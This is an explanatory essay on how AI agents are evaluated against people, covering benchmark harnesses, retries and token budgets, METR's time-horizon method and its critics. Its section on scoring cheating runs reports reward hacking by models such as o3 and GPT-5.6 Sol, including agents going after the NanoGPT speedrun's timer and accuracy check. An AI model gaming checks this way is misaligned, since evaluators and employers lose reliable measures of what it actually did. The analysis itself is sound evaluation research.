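| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The two famous scores come from different effort settings, but that explains little of the gap between them. When both runs use the same setting, the gap is still 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high. Astra scored higher with its reasoning preserved and effort set to none than it did at maximum effort without preserved reasoning. It was also cheaper to run with its reasoning preserved at every effort setting.

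OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

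Press reports then combined figures from the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison in which Astra's 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness alone, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

Neither harness gives the model the same conditions as people. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad, whereas the Standard harness lets a model keep written notes. But people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and a model can't if the harness discards its reasoning. The Provider Adapter is probably fairer for comparing models with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different developers, which is ARC Prize's main reason for keeping it. ARC Prize also expects a future AGI to be able to win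 under that harness's minimal conditions. It now reports both scores with labels.

A third harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run its own programs, and Astra built maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers could not run code.

The human baseline on this benchmark, a score of 100%, represents the typical player who finished each level, and many players didn't finish. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Sol scored below that estimate with either harness. Astra's 62.7% is above it but comes from a different set of games. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels.

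### Token budgets and repeated attempts

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, an agent can use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) say that testing a model with a tight limit and a single chance to answer is like testing a human expert under severe time pressure. At the UK's AI Security Institute, they gave six models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance. Scores on advanced mathematics, command-line work and expert-knowledge questions kept rising well past the usual limits. Newer models did especially well at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and were more reliable. A benchmark that keeps the small budget of its first year can therefore understate how much models have improved since.

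The models could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Repeated attempts alone can raise a score substantially. An agent that passes a task 30% of the time has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of passing at least once in four independent attempts (pass@4).

The assumption of independence matters a great deal. An average of 30% across many tasks can arise in several ways, and extra attempts do not help equally in each:

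| How an agent averages 30% | Best of four attempts |
|---|---|
| It passes every task 30% of the time | 76% |
| It passes half the tasks 60% of the time and never passes the rest | 49% |
| It always passes 30% of the tasks and never passes the rest | 30% |

Trying again helps an agent that failed because of bad luck, but not one that lacks a necessary skill. The gap between the single-attempt and best-of-four scores therefore helps distinguish these causes of failure, and reporting only one score hides it.

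Somebody also has to recognise the successful attempt. If four attempts produce four different ledgers and nobody can tell which is correct, picking one at random brings the success rate back to 30%. When programs have reliable automatic tests, picking a correct attempt is easy and the gains from retrying can be very large. METR's review cites AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from almost nothing on the first try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. METR notes that without a reliable check, common methods such as a majority vote stop helping after several hundred attempts.

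McFadyen and colleagues separated these effects by testing the models with and without telling them whether each answer was right. Allowing repeated submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks where they tested this. Telling the model whether it had succeeded helped most on expert-knowledge questions and a set of software repair tasks. Such feedback is realistic for a programmer, who can run tests, but a doctor may never learn whether their advice was right.

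Extra attempts raise an agent's score, just as extra people raise a human baseline that counts a task as solved if any one of them solves it. Comparing an agent's best of four attempts with the average score of individual people therefore gives the agent three extra chances. A company might use the agent this way, but then the extra attempts and the method of choosing among them are part of the system being tested.

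### How to score a run that cheated

Reward hacking means gaining a passing score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task as intended. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found it in 0.7% of OpenAI o3's runs on HCAST, a large collection of METR's software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, or roughly 30% of runs. METR suggests this is because agents on RE-Bench could see the whole scoring program, or because the tasks were harder. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference in the task where METR tried it.

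METR's human baseliners had money at stake and could have cheated too, but METR knows of only one who did anything similar. A few people did start their clocks late, which an agent cannot do. A scoring rule with a loophole can therefore favour the agent even when the same rule applies to humans, unless the evaluator finds and removes the runs that used the loophole.

In June 2026 this problem made a headline measurement almost meaningless. METR (2026) set out to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the human time of the tasks that it completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent harness, and it obtained three very different values:

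| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The same runs can produce three different time horizons, depending on how the evaluator grades cheating. Suppose an agent makes twelve attempts at tasks that take people 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three without cheating and cheats its way to a pass in six. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 3 out of 12, or 25%, and its 50% horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If the evaluator leaves out the six cheating runs, the rate is 3 out of 6, or 50%, and the horizon is about 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 9 out of 12, or 75%, and the horizon is longer than 20 hours. METR fits a curve to results from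 tasks of many lengths, so changing a few grades on the longest tasks can greatly shift the point where the curve crosses 50%.

Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method, and it suits an employer who wants to know how often the agent will do the job as asked. It can understate what the model can do, because a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Leaving out the cheating runs assumes that they would otherwise have gone like the rest. For Sol, it also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval stretches to 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success mostly measures how well the model finds loopholes, which matters for security but is of little use to an employer assessing the model for software work.

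METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would be a better remedy, although that takes time and a capable model may find new loopholes. METR had to do this on the NanoGPT speedrun, where it moved the timer and the accuracy check out of the agents' reach after several rounds of attempted cheating.

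Some improvements there fell between honest work and cheating. One was to stop training as soon as the model reached the target accuracy. The contest's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have rejected those he found too brittle to be useful. METR estimates that he would have accepted changes accounting for about 60% of Opus 4.8's measured speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

### Whether conditions can be equal

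Some conditions, such as time limits, are easy to equalise. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google's Gemini Deep Think reached its gold-medal score within the contestants' limit of 4.5 hours, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026). But a time limit doesn't restrict how much computing power a model may use, and a human contestant can't add capacity in the same way. An evaluator who equalises time, money or the number of attempts will usually leave the other two unequal.

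One view is that agents and humans should take the test under conditions as similar as possible, with the same instructions, tools, time and number of tries. Burnell and colleagues take this view for most of those conditions. Evaluators can then be more confident that a difference in scores comes from the test-takers. This approach suits scientific questions about ability, such as whether a model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from as little experience as a person needs.

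The opposing view is that identical conditions are artificial, because agents and people have different strengths. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what people cost, so the cost of one human attempt would cover about thirty agent runs. Limiting the agent to a single attempt would ignore an advantage that any buyer could use, at least where checking the results is cheap.

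An engineer who has worked on a program for three years knows why its odd parts are there and whom to ask about them. Most benchmark tasks are self-contained so that an outsider can attempt them, and METR lists this among the ways its own tasks differ from real work. Giving an agent and a newly hired contractor the same instructions is fair to both, but it removes the advantage an experienced employee would have.

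OpenAI argues for testing models with the settings its customers use, which is reasonable for anyone deciding whether to buy the model. It would be equally reasonable to test people as they normally work, with their colleagues, their files and several days to think. Evaluators rarely do this, because it is expensive and the results would depend on the particular office.

Both views are defensible because they answer different questions. METR's review of the possible comparisons makes it easier to choose among them:

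| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Scores at the same budget | Who does better work for this amount of time or money? |
| Costs at the same score | Who reaches this quality more cheaply? |
| The budget at which the curves cross | Up to what budget is the agent the better choice? |
| The largest saving at any score | How much can a firm save by starting with the agent and then switching to people? |

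An expenditure horizon of $3,300 doesn't mean that an agent is worth $3,300 to its user. The horizon is the amount of spending at which the agent and people achieve the same result. Suppose people charge $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and an agent delivers the first 1% for $500 but needs $3,750 to reach 1.5%. People would also charge $3,750 for 1.5%, so the horizon is $3,750, and a firm that ran the agent that far would save nothing. A sensible firm would stop the agent near $500, having saved $2,000, and hire people for the rest.

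Retries also change the cost comparison. If an attempt costs $5 and succeeds 30% of the time, the expected cost of a success is $5 / 0.3, or about $17, provided that failures are harmless and checking is free. If a person charges $100 and succeeds 80% of the time, the expected cost is $125. The agent is less reliable on each attempt but cheaper per success. If every failed attempt reaches a customer, or an expert has to spend an hour checking each attempt, the person may be cheaper.

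An agent may eventually outperform people at every budget. The curves would then never cross, and the expenditure horizon would have no finite value. METR points out that evaluators could still compare how much it costs agents and people to reach the same score.

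## The time horizon and whether human time measures difficulty

Even on a fair test, an agent's score depends on how hard the tasks are. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by replacing the score with the time people need for tasks that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. GPT-2, released in 2019, has a horizon of about two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, has one of about 110 minutes. Putting both on the same chart makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents.

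### From human runs to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from three suites. METR has since expanded the collection to 228 tasks.

| Suite | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (software atomic actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a script that converts data to another format (56 minutes) |
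| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Make a model's training script run faster |

For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. On HCAST they worked in the same computer environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. METR's own employees did the SWAA tasks with a more precise timer, because the usual set-up can add tens of seconds to a two-second task.

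A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicts agents' success better. According to METR, ordinary averages would have been about 25% higher. RE-Bench is an exception because everyone gets eight hours, so the human time is eight hours by definition. An agent passes if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

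Some tasks have no valid human time, for example because too few people succeeded, so METR relies on an expert's judgement for them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share at 29% of the 228 tasks.

METR then runs each agent on every task, six times in the current procedure, and grades each run as pass or fail. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from human time. Tasks that closely resemble each other count for less, so a large family of similar puzzles doesn't dominate the result. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

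### The formula for an agent with a one-hour horizon

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 80% means odds of 4. METR's curve assumes that

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* · log₂(*t*)

where *t* is the task's human time and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A larger *a* means a more capable agent, and a larger *b* means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0, so the horizon is *h* = 2<sup>a/b</sup>.

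If *b* is ln 2 (about 0.69) and the 50% horizon is 60 minutes, each doubling of human time halves the odds of success, and the formula reduces to odds = 60/*t*, with *t* in minutes.

| Human time of the task | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 99 | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1/4 | 20% |
| 8 hours | 1/8 | 11% |

The hour in a one-hour horizon is the time a task takes people, not the time the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running page of results, explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, and this agent completes four-fifths of the 15-minute tasks and a fifth of the four-hour ones.

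Completing many short tasks also doesn't lengthen an AI agent's time horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR uses "long task" to mean something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous attempts.

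### Whether 50% is a low bar

In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and alarm spread on social media. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. In the example above, raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% cuts the horizon from an hour to about 36 seconds, a factor of 99.

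A higher bar can also change which agent comes out ahead. In METR's original fits, Claude Opus 4.5 had a much longer 50% horizon than GPT-5, but its curve was flatter, with a *b* of 0.40 against GPT-5's 0.58. The horizon at any other success rate is *h* · 2<sup>−ln(odds)/b</sup>, which gives roughly these values:

| Success rate | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
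| 80% | 26 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 34 seconds | 6 seconds |

Opus 4.5 is far ahead at 50%, level at 80% and behind at 99%, but the 99% figures are calculated, not measured. Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, METR can't fit its top and bottom separately. METR points out that an agent that improves on very long tasks can get a flatter curve, and therefore a lower 80% horizon, even if it hasn't become worse at anything.

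METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty, because if 2% were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

Marcus is therefore right that the chart gives no evidence of very high reliability. His objection applies less to the growth the chart shows. In the original data, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, but it doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207. The similar doubling times are weaker evidence than they seem, because both horizons are calculated from the same two-parameter curve.

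A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may pass some of them consistently and fail others consistently. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the model's time horizon. GPT-5 passed about a third of them every time, failed another third every time and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew in advance which tasks GPT-5 passes every time could rely on it for some work of this length.

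Agents' consistency also affects the horizon for repeated success. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, requiring the agent in the one-hour example to succeed four times in a row would cut its 50% horizon by a factor of 5.3. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, in which the horizon fell by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4, averaged over models. The reduction is smaller because an agent that has passed a task once will probably pass it again.

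### Contractors and maintainers

How long a task takes a person depends on what they already know. METR's baseliners had the relevant skills but had never seen the project. To test how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues used a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and compared its maintainers with outside contractors of the kind who supply METR's human times.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor |
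|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes, with a solution that still needed changes |
| 9, second part (contractor did a slight variant) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Agents succeeded about as often as METR's curves predict if task length is measured by the contractors' times, and clearly less often than the maintainers' times would predict. For example, Issue 11 required adding simple comments to ten files. The maintainers finished it in under five minutes, but agents did not fully succeed in any of about 30 runs.

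If those ratios held generally, an agent with a one-hour horizon would have a horizon of 3 to 12 minutes when measured against people who know the code. Five issues are far too few to establish the ratios, but the direction is unsurprising. METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours.

METR's baseliners were probably more skilled than the average software engineer. An average engineer would take longer on the same tasks, so using average engineers' times would give the same agent a longer time horizon.

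### The failed human runs

People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at METR's longer tasks, which come from HCAST and RE-Bench. METR leaves out the failed attempts when it calculates human times, which makes tasks look shorter than they are.

Estimating a task's length from successful human runs alone can underestimate it. Suppose four engineers attempt a task. One finishes in two hours, another in eight, and the other two give up after eight hours. The geometric mean of the successful runs is four hours, but only half of the engineers finished within eight, so the typical engineer needs at least eight hours. An agent that passes such tasks half the time would get a four-hour horizon, though eight hours or more might be fairer. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be largest on the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

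They dropped the failures partly because some baseliners lacked the expertise for a particular task and others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps out of boredom. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or quit, because they could earn more by moving on to another task. A failure of this kind is weak evidence of how long the task takes.

Leaving out the failures also means that every task in the suite has a human time, as though people always succeed, while the agent's failures all count. When Kwa and colleagues applied the agents' method to the baseliners and included their failures, the baseliners' 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours. One might have expected around eight, since they were paid to work for up to eight hours per task.

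By this measure, o3's time horizon of 110 minutes had already passed the 1.5 hours of METR's baseliners in 2025. Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5 hours artificially low because the baseliners had an incentive to quit, and they are probably right. But nobody knows how much higher the figure would be if the baseliners had been paid to persist, so an eight-hour time horizon can't yet be taken to mean that a model is as capable as a person given eight hours.

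### Where the human and agent curves cross

People, like agents, become less reliable as tasks get longer, so a fixed success threshold of 50% or 80% may require more of agents on long tasks than people achieve. One proposed alternative is to measure the longest task on which the agent is still more reliable than METR's human baseliners, which is where their fitted curves cross.

If the agent's curve has the values *a* and *b*, and the human curve has *a*<sub>h</sub> and *b*<sub>h</sub>, they cross at

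log₂(*t*) = (*a* − *a*<sub>h</sub>) / (*b* − *b*<sub>h</sub>).

For GPT-5, *a* is 4.1 and *b* is 0.58. For the baseliners, they are 2.55 and 0.39. With unrounded values, the curves cross at 269 minutes, or about four and a half hours. GPT-5 is more reliable than the baseliners on tasks shorter than this and less reliable on longer ones, because human success falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

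This measure avoids an arbitrary bar, but it is extremely sensitive to the human data. Opus 4.5's *b* of 0.40 is almost the same as the baseliners', so the denominator is close to zero and the crossing point is 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The only sensible reading is that Opus 4.5 was at least as reliable as METR's baseliners at every length METR tested.

Suppose better-motivated people would be about twice as good on the hardest tasks. METR's human curve gives a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks. Raising that rate to 50%, while leaving the human *a* unchanged, moves Opus 4.5's crossing point to 36 minutes, slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose crossing point falls to 39 minutes under the same assumption. Whether a model appears better than people at everything or only on tasks of up to about half an hour can therefore depend on a single assumption about how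 hard the contractors tried. The proposal addresses a better question than the 50% horizon does, but METR's human data are not good enough to answer it.

### Pay, recruitment and leaked solutions

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the human times are too flawed to support the chart. The HCAST team recruited 140 engineers, mainly through the professional networks of METR's employees, and Witkin estimates that each human time is based on about three successful runs. He calls it unscientific to generalise from so few people in one social circle to software engineers in general. He also objects that METR paid by the hour, so slower baseliners earned more.

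The bonuses weaken the objection about pay. By Witkin's own account, a baseliner who succeeded received half the hourly rate multiplied by everyone's average time on the task, and the fastest received a further bonus of the full rate multiplied by that average. Take an engineer on $80 an hour and a task with an average time of four hours:

| Time taken | Total pay | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | $640 | $107 |
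| 4 hours | $480 | $120 |
| 3 hours, the fastest | $720 | $240 |

Someone with no other work and no hope of being the fastest gains $160 by stretching four hours of work to six, but anyone who can move on to another task earns more per hour by working quickly. Kwa and colleagues observed people moving on in this way, quitting early to start something else.

The small and unusual sample is a more serious problem. METR accepts that human times are imprecise and that top engineers would have been faster, but argues that the overall trend holds despite such errors. Random noise in the human times made little difference in its tests, and doubling every human time would double every horizon without changing how fast horizons grow.

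METR makes the same argument about errors that grow with task length, since its longest tasks take humans about 10,000 times as long as its shortest, a range of 13.3 doublings. If METR overstated human times by more as tasks got longer, up to a factor of two for the longest, the true range would still be 12.3 doublings, and growth over the whole period would be only about 8% slower than it appears.

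This argument holds for the whole range but not for a short part of it. Growth from 30 minutes to five hours is 3.3 doublings, so a twofold error that arose during that period would account for almost a third of them. METR concedes that most of its longer tasks have no human baseline and that it could therefore have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Witkin's criticism applies more to the recent part of the chart, which gets most of the attention, than to the rise since GPT-2.

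Witkin also objects that agents may have seen some of HCAST's answers in their training data. About a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions. He matched 35 of the 46 task families that METR used, and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks without public solutions. Memorised answers would raise an agent's horizon without making it more capable. The issues from METR's own repository provide a small check, since no model could have seen them. Agents did about as well on them as the contractors' times predicted, but there were too few issues to rule out a moderate effect from memorisation.

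### Whether longer means harder

In *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (Scholl, 2025), Scholl argues that time is the wrong unit for difficulty, an objection that better measurements of human time would not answer. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be strange to say that Amundsen's achievement was three fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand is difficult because it takes so much energy, factoring an enormous number because it takes so much computation, and persuading a head of state to end a war because it depends on another person. Scholl doubts that one scale can measure all of these kinds of difficulty.

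METR's definition of a task excludes some of his examples, such as the canal, because many people can share the digging. The comparison between Shannon and Amundsen still stands, and METR doesn't claim that its scale could account for it. METR reports that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. It also cites a set of freelance programming jobs where the price, which should reflect the hours of work, had no relation to whether models succeeded, and it doesn't know why.

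The scale does much better on its own suite, where Kwa and colleagues found that human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in how often models succeed. Some tasks are still much harder for agents than others of the same length. Two of the hardest require guessing a hidden function with little feedback, because each piece of information about it comes with a penalty. Human time therefore predicts average success across many software tasks fairly well, but it is a poor guide to any particular task.

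In a comment below the essay, a co-author of METR's paper disputed Scholl's description of the paper's checks, which included trying the method on another software benchmark and on the repository issues. Scholl accepted the correction but still found the checks narrow, because he wants to know whether the scale predicts when AI could transform the world. Even if it doesn't, it could still be useful for comparing software agents.

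### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this using the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. They replaced log₂(*t*) in the formula with a spline, a flexible smooth curve, and required only that difficulty never fall as human time rises. The data determine how steep the curve is at each task length.

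Their second statistical model draws on item-response theory, which is used in many school examinations to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of the questions together. Here it estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each task. A task's difficulty is the spline's value for the time people take to complete it, with adjustments for the task's family and for the individual task. Two tasks that each take people an hour can therefore differ in difficulty.

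To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian fitted them to four fifths of the task families and predicted success on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every family had been left out once. On average, both models predicted better than a straight-line version of METR's formula on all 12 measures of accuracy, but for most individual AI models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

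The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for agents. This may be because much of the time difference between a 5-minute and a 15-minute task has nothing to do with the difficulty of the work. Kwa and colleagues watched METR's recordings of 50 baseline runs and found that, on 5-to-15-minute tasks, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

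A simplified example shows why equal multiples of time can represent unequal gains in ability. Suppose difficulty is nearly flat between 3 and 30 minutes, where each doubling of human time adds only 0.1 units, while each doubling between 30 minutes and 5 hours adds one unit. Both ranges span a tenfold increase in time, or about 3.3 doublings, but the first requires 0.33 units more ability and the second requires 3.3. METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold advance.

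Horizons inside the flat stretch are also unstable. With the same numbers and *b* equal to ln 2, an agent that passes half of all 4-minute tasks would pass about 47% of 16-minute tasks. Gaining about three percentage points on the 16-minute tasks would quadruple its horizon. This instability affects GPT-4, GPT-4o and several other models from 2023 and 2024, whose horizons METR placed between about 4 and 30 minutes. For some of them, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

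Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted the estimated abilities without converting them into minutes, and rescaled them to fit METR's chart, the points were almost identical to METR's. METR's figures may therefore be good measures of ability, even where the minutes are misleading if taken literally. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that nothing guarantees a straight line for tasks longer than those in the suite, where another flat or steep stretch could begin.

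### A half-life for agents

If an agent can do an eight-hour task, it isn't obvious why it can't do a 16-hour task, which might seem to be one eight-hour task after another. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing during each minute of human time. Success then declines like radioactivity, and the 50% horizon *h* is the agent's half-life:

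chance of success = (1/2)<sup>t/h</sup>.

An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, because doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. This pattern would arise if tasks consisted of many steps that all had to succeed and agents rarely recovered from mistakes.

Ord's formula puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32). METR had measured about a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (15 minutes against 59), which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The two formulas also give similar results for very high reliability. An agent with a one-hour horizon has a 99% horizon of 52 seconds by Ord's formula and 36 seconds by the logistic curve in the earlier example. They differ most on long tasks, where Ord's formula gives this agent a 6% chance on a four-hour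 task and 0.4% on an eight-hour task, while the logistic curve gives 20% and 11%.

METR's human baseliners did not fit Ord's model of a constant failure rate. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so the model would put their success rate at 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better than AI agents at correcting their mistakes, or that the human curve may simply combine people of different ability.

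Later data suggested that agents' failure rate is not constant either. According to Zhao, Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve and found that the failure rate seemed to fall as tasks went on, for people and, less strongly, for the best models. Ord then withdrew his hypothesis and concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on."

Zhao argues that this conclusion doesn't follow from the curves either, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes for a certain agent and the other half have a half-life of four hours. The failure rate is constant on every task, but the average behaves differently:

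| Human time | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Average | Constant rate, starting from the same average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25% | 84% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% | 30% |
| 4 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% | 9% |
| 8 hours | almost 0% | 25% | 13% | 0.8% |

Nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones, so the average success rate falls slowly, as if the agent became more reliable as it worked. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original essay. Zhao proves that every logistic curve with a *b* of ln 2 or less, including those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, could come from a mixture of constant failure rates. Rates that rise during a task could produce the same curve.

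Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant within each task, two runs at a given length should both succeed as often as a single run succeeds at twice that length. In the table, two runs at four hours both succeed on 25% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones. The average is about 13%, the same as for one run at eight hours. If two runs both succeed more often than one run at twice the length, the failure rate rises during the task.

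Zhao applied the test to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. For five frontier models on METR's original suite, both runs succeeded too often even for a constant rate. On the enlarged suite, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test also assumes that a four-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for longer. METR's data can't be used to check this, because they include no task at two lengths. Zhao notes that the same pattern could arise if human time measured difficulty only loosely.

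*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) avoids that assumption by varying length within each kind of task, over 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best fit was a success rate that fell by the same proportion with each added unit of length, as Ord's original model predicts. In the others, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. The speed of the decline depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the model. A constant failure rate may therefore describe many agents on one kind of task, but the rate may differ for another kind that takes a person just as long.

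## Whether benchmark tasks stand for work in general

Success depends on the kind of task as well as its length, so a time horizon describes only the kinds of task in the suite. METR warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do every intellectual task a newcomer could do in two hours, because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A conclusion about work in general is justified only if the tasks are representative of that work.

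### Population, sampling rule and weights

Suppose an accounting firm wants to know how much of its bookkeeping an agent could do. It first needs a population of jobs, such as every job its bookkeepers logged last year. It then needs a sampling rule that gives each job a known chance of selection, so that nobody can pick only the jobs easiest to test. It also needs weights that set how much each job counts.

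If job *i* has weight *w*<sub>i</sub> and the agent's success rate on it is *ψ*<sub>i</sub>, the figure the firm wants is

*A* = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> *ψ*<sub>i</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>,

summed over the whole log. To estimate it from a sample, the firm replaces *w*<sub>i</sub> with *w*<sub>i</sub>/*q*<sub>i</sub>, where *q*<sub>i</sub> is the job's chance of selection. A job with one chance in a hundred then stands for a hundred jobs like it.

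The weight given to each task can affect the overall score as much as the choice of agent. Suppose a work log contains 900 ledger corrections that take ten minutes each and 100 year-end closings that take ten hours each. An agent that passes 90% of the corrections and 20% of the closings scores 83% if every task counts equally, but about 29% if tasks are weighted by the time they take.

| How the firm counts | Agent's score |
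|---|---|
| Every job counts the same | 83% |
| Every hour of work counts the same | 29% |
| A test with 50 jobs of each kind, unweighted | 55% |

The firm can learn from the first figure how many jobs it could hand over and from the second how many hours it could save, but the third describes only the test.

Few agent benchmarks have a sampling rule like this. In METR (2026), one of the time-horizon paper's main authors explains that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. This is sensible for tracking progress, since a test that every model fails is useless, but it favours the kinds of work that models are about to get better at. The author also concedes that the population of tasks behind the suite is not very well defined, so reasonable people could extend it to longer tasks in different ways and get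 quite different trends.

### What a script can grade

A script can cheaply grade the thousands of trials a benchmark may require, but it needs something definite to check, such as a number, a file in a set format or a program that passes certain tests. The instructions therefore have to specify the result. The test environment also has to contain everything the agent needs, because a live website or a busy colleague would behave differently on each trial. Correcting a ledger meets these requirements, but a job like "find out why clients are leaving and suggest what to do" meets none of them. The newsletter Understanding AI makes the same criticism of METR's chart and most AI benchmarks, saying that their tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while much human work isn't.

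Kwa and colleagues themselves listed ways in which METR's tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin quotes their list, including that the tasks are scored automatically and involve no other agents to work with or compete against. There is also no pressure to economise on a scarce resource, and in few of the tasks would a single mistake have serious consequences.

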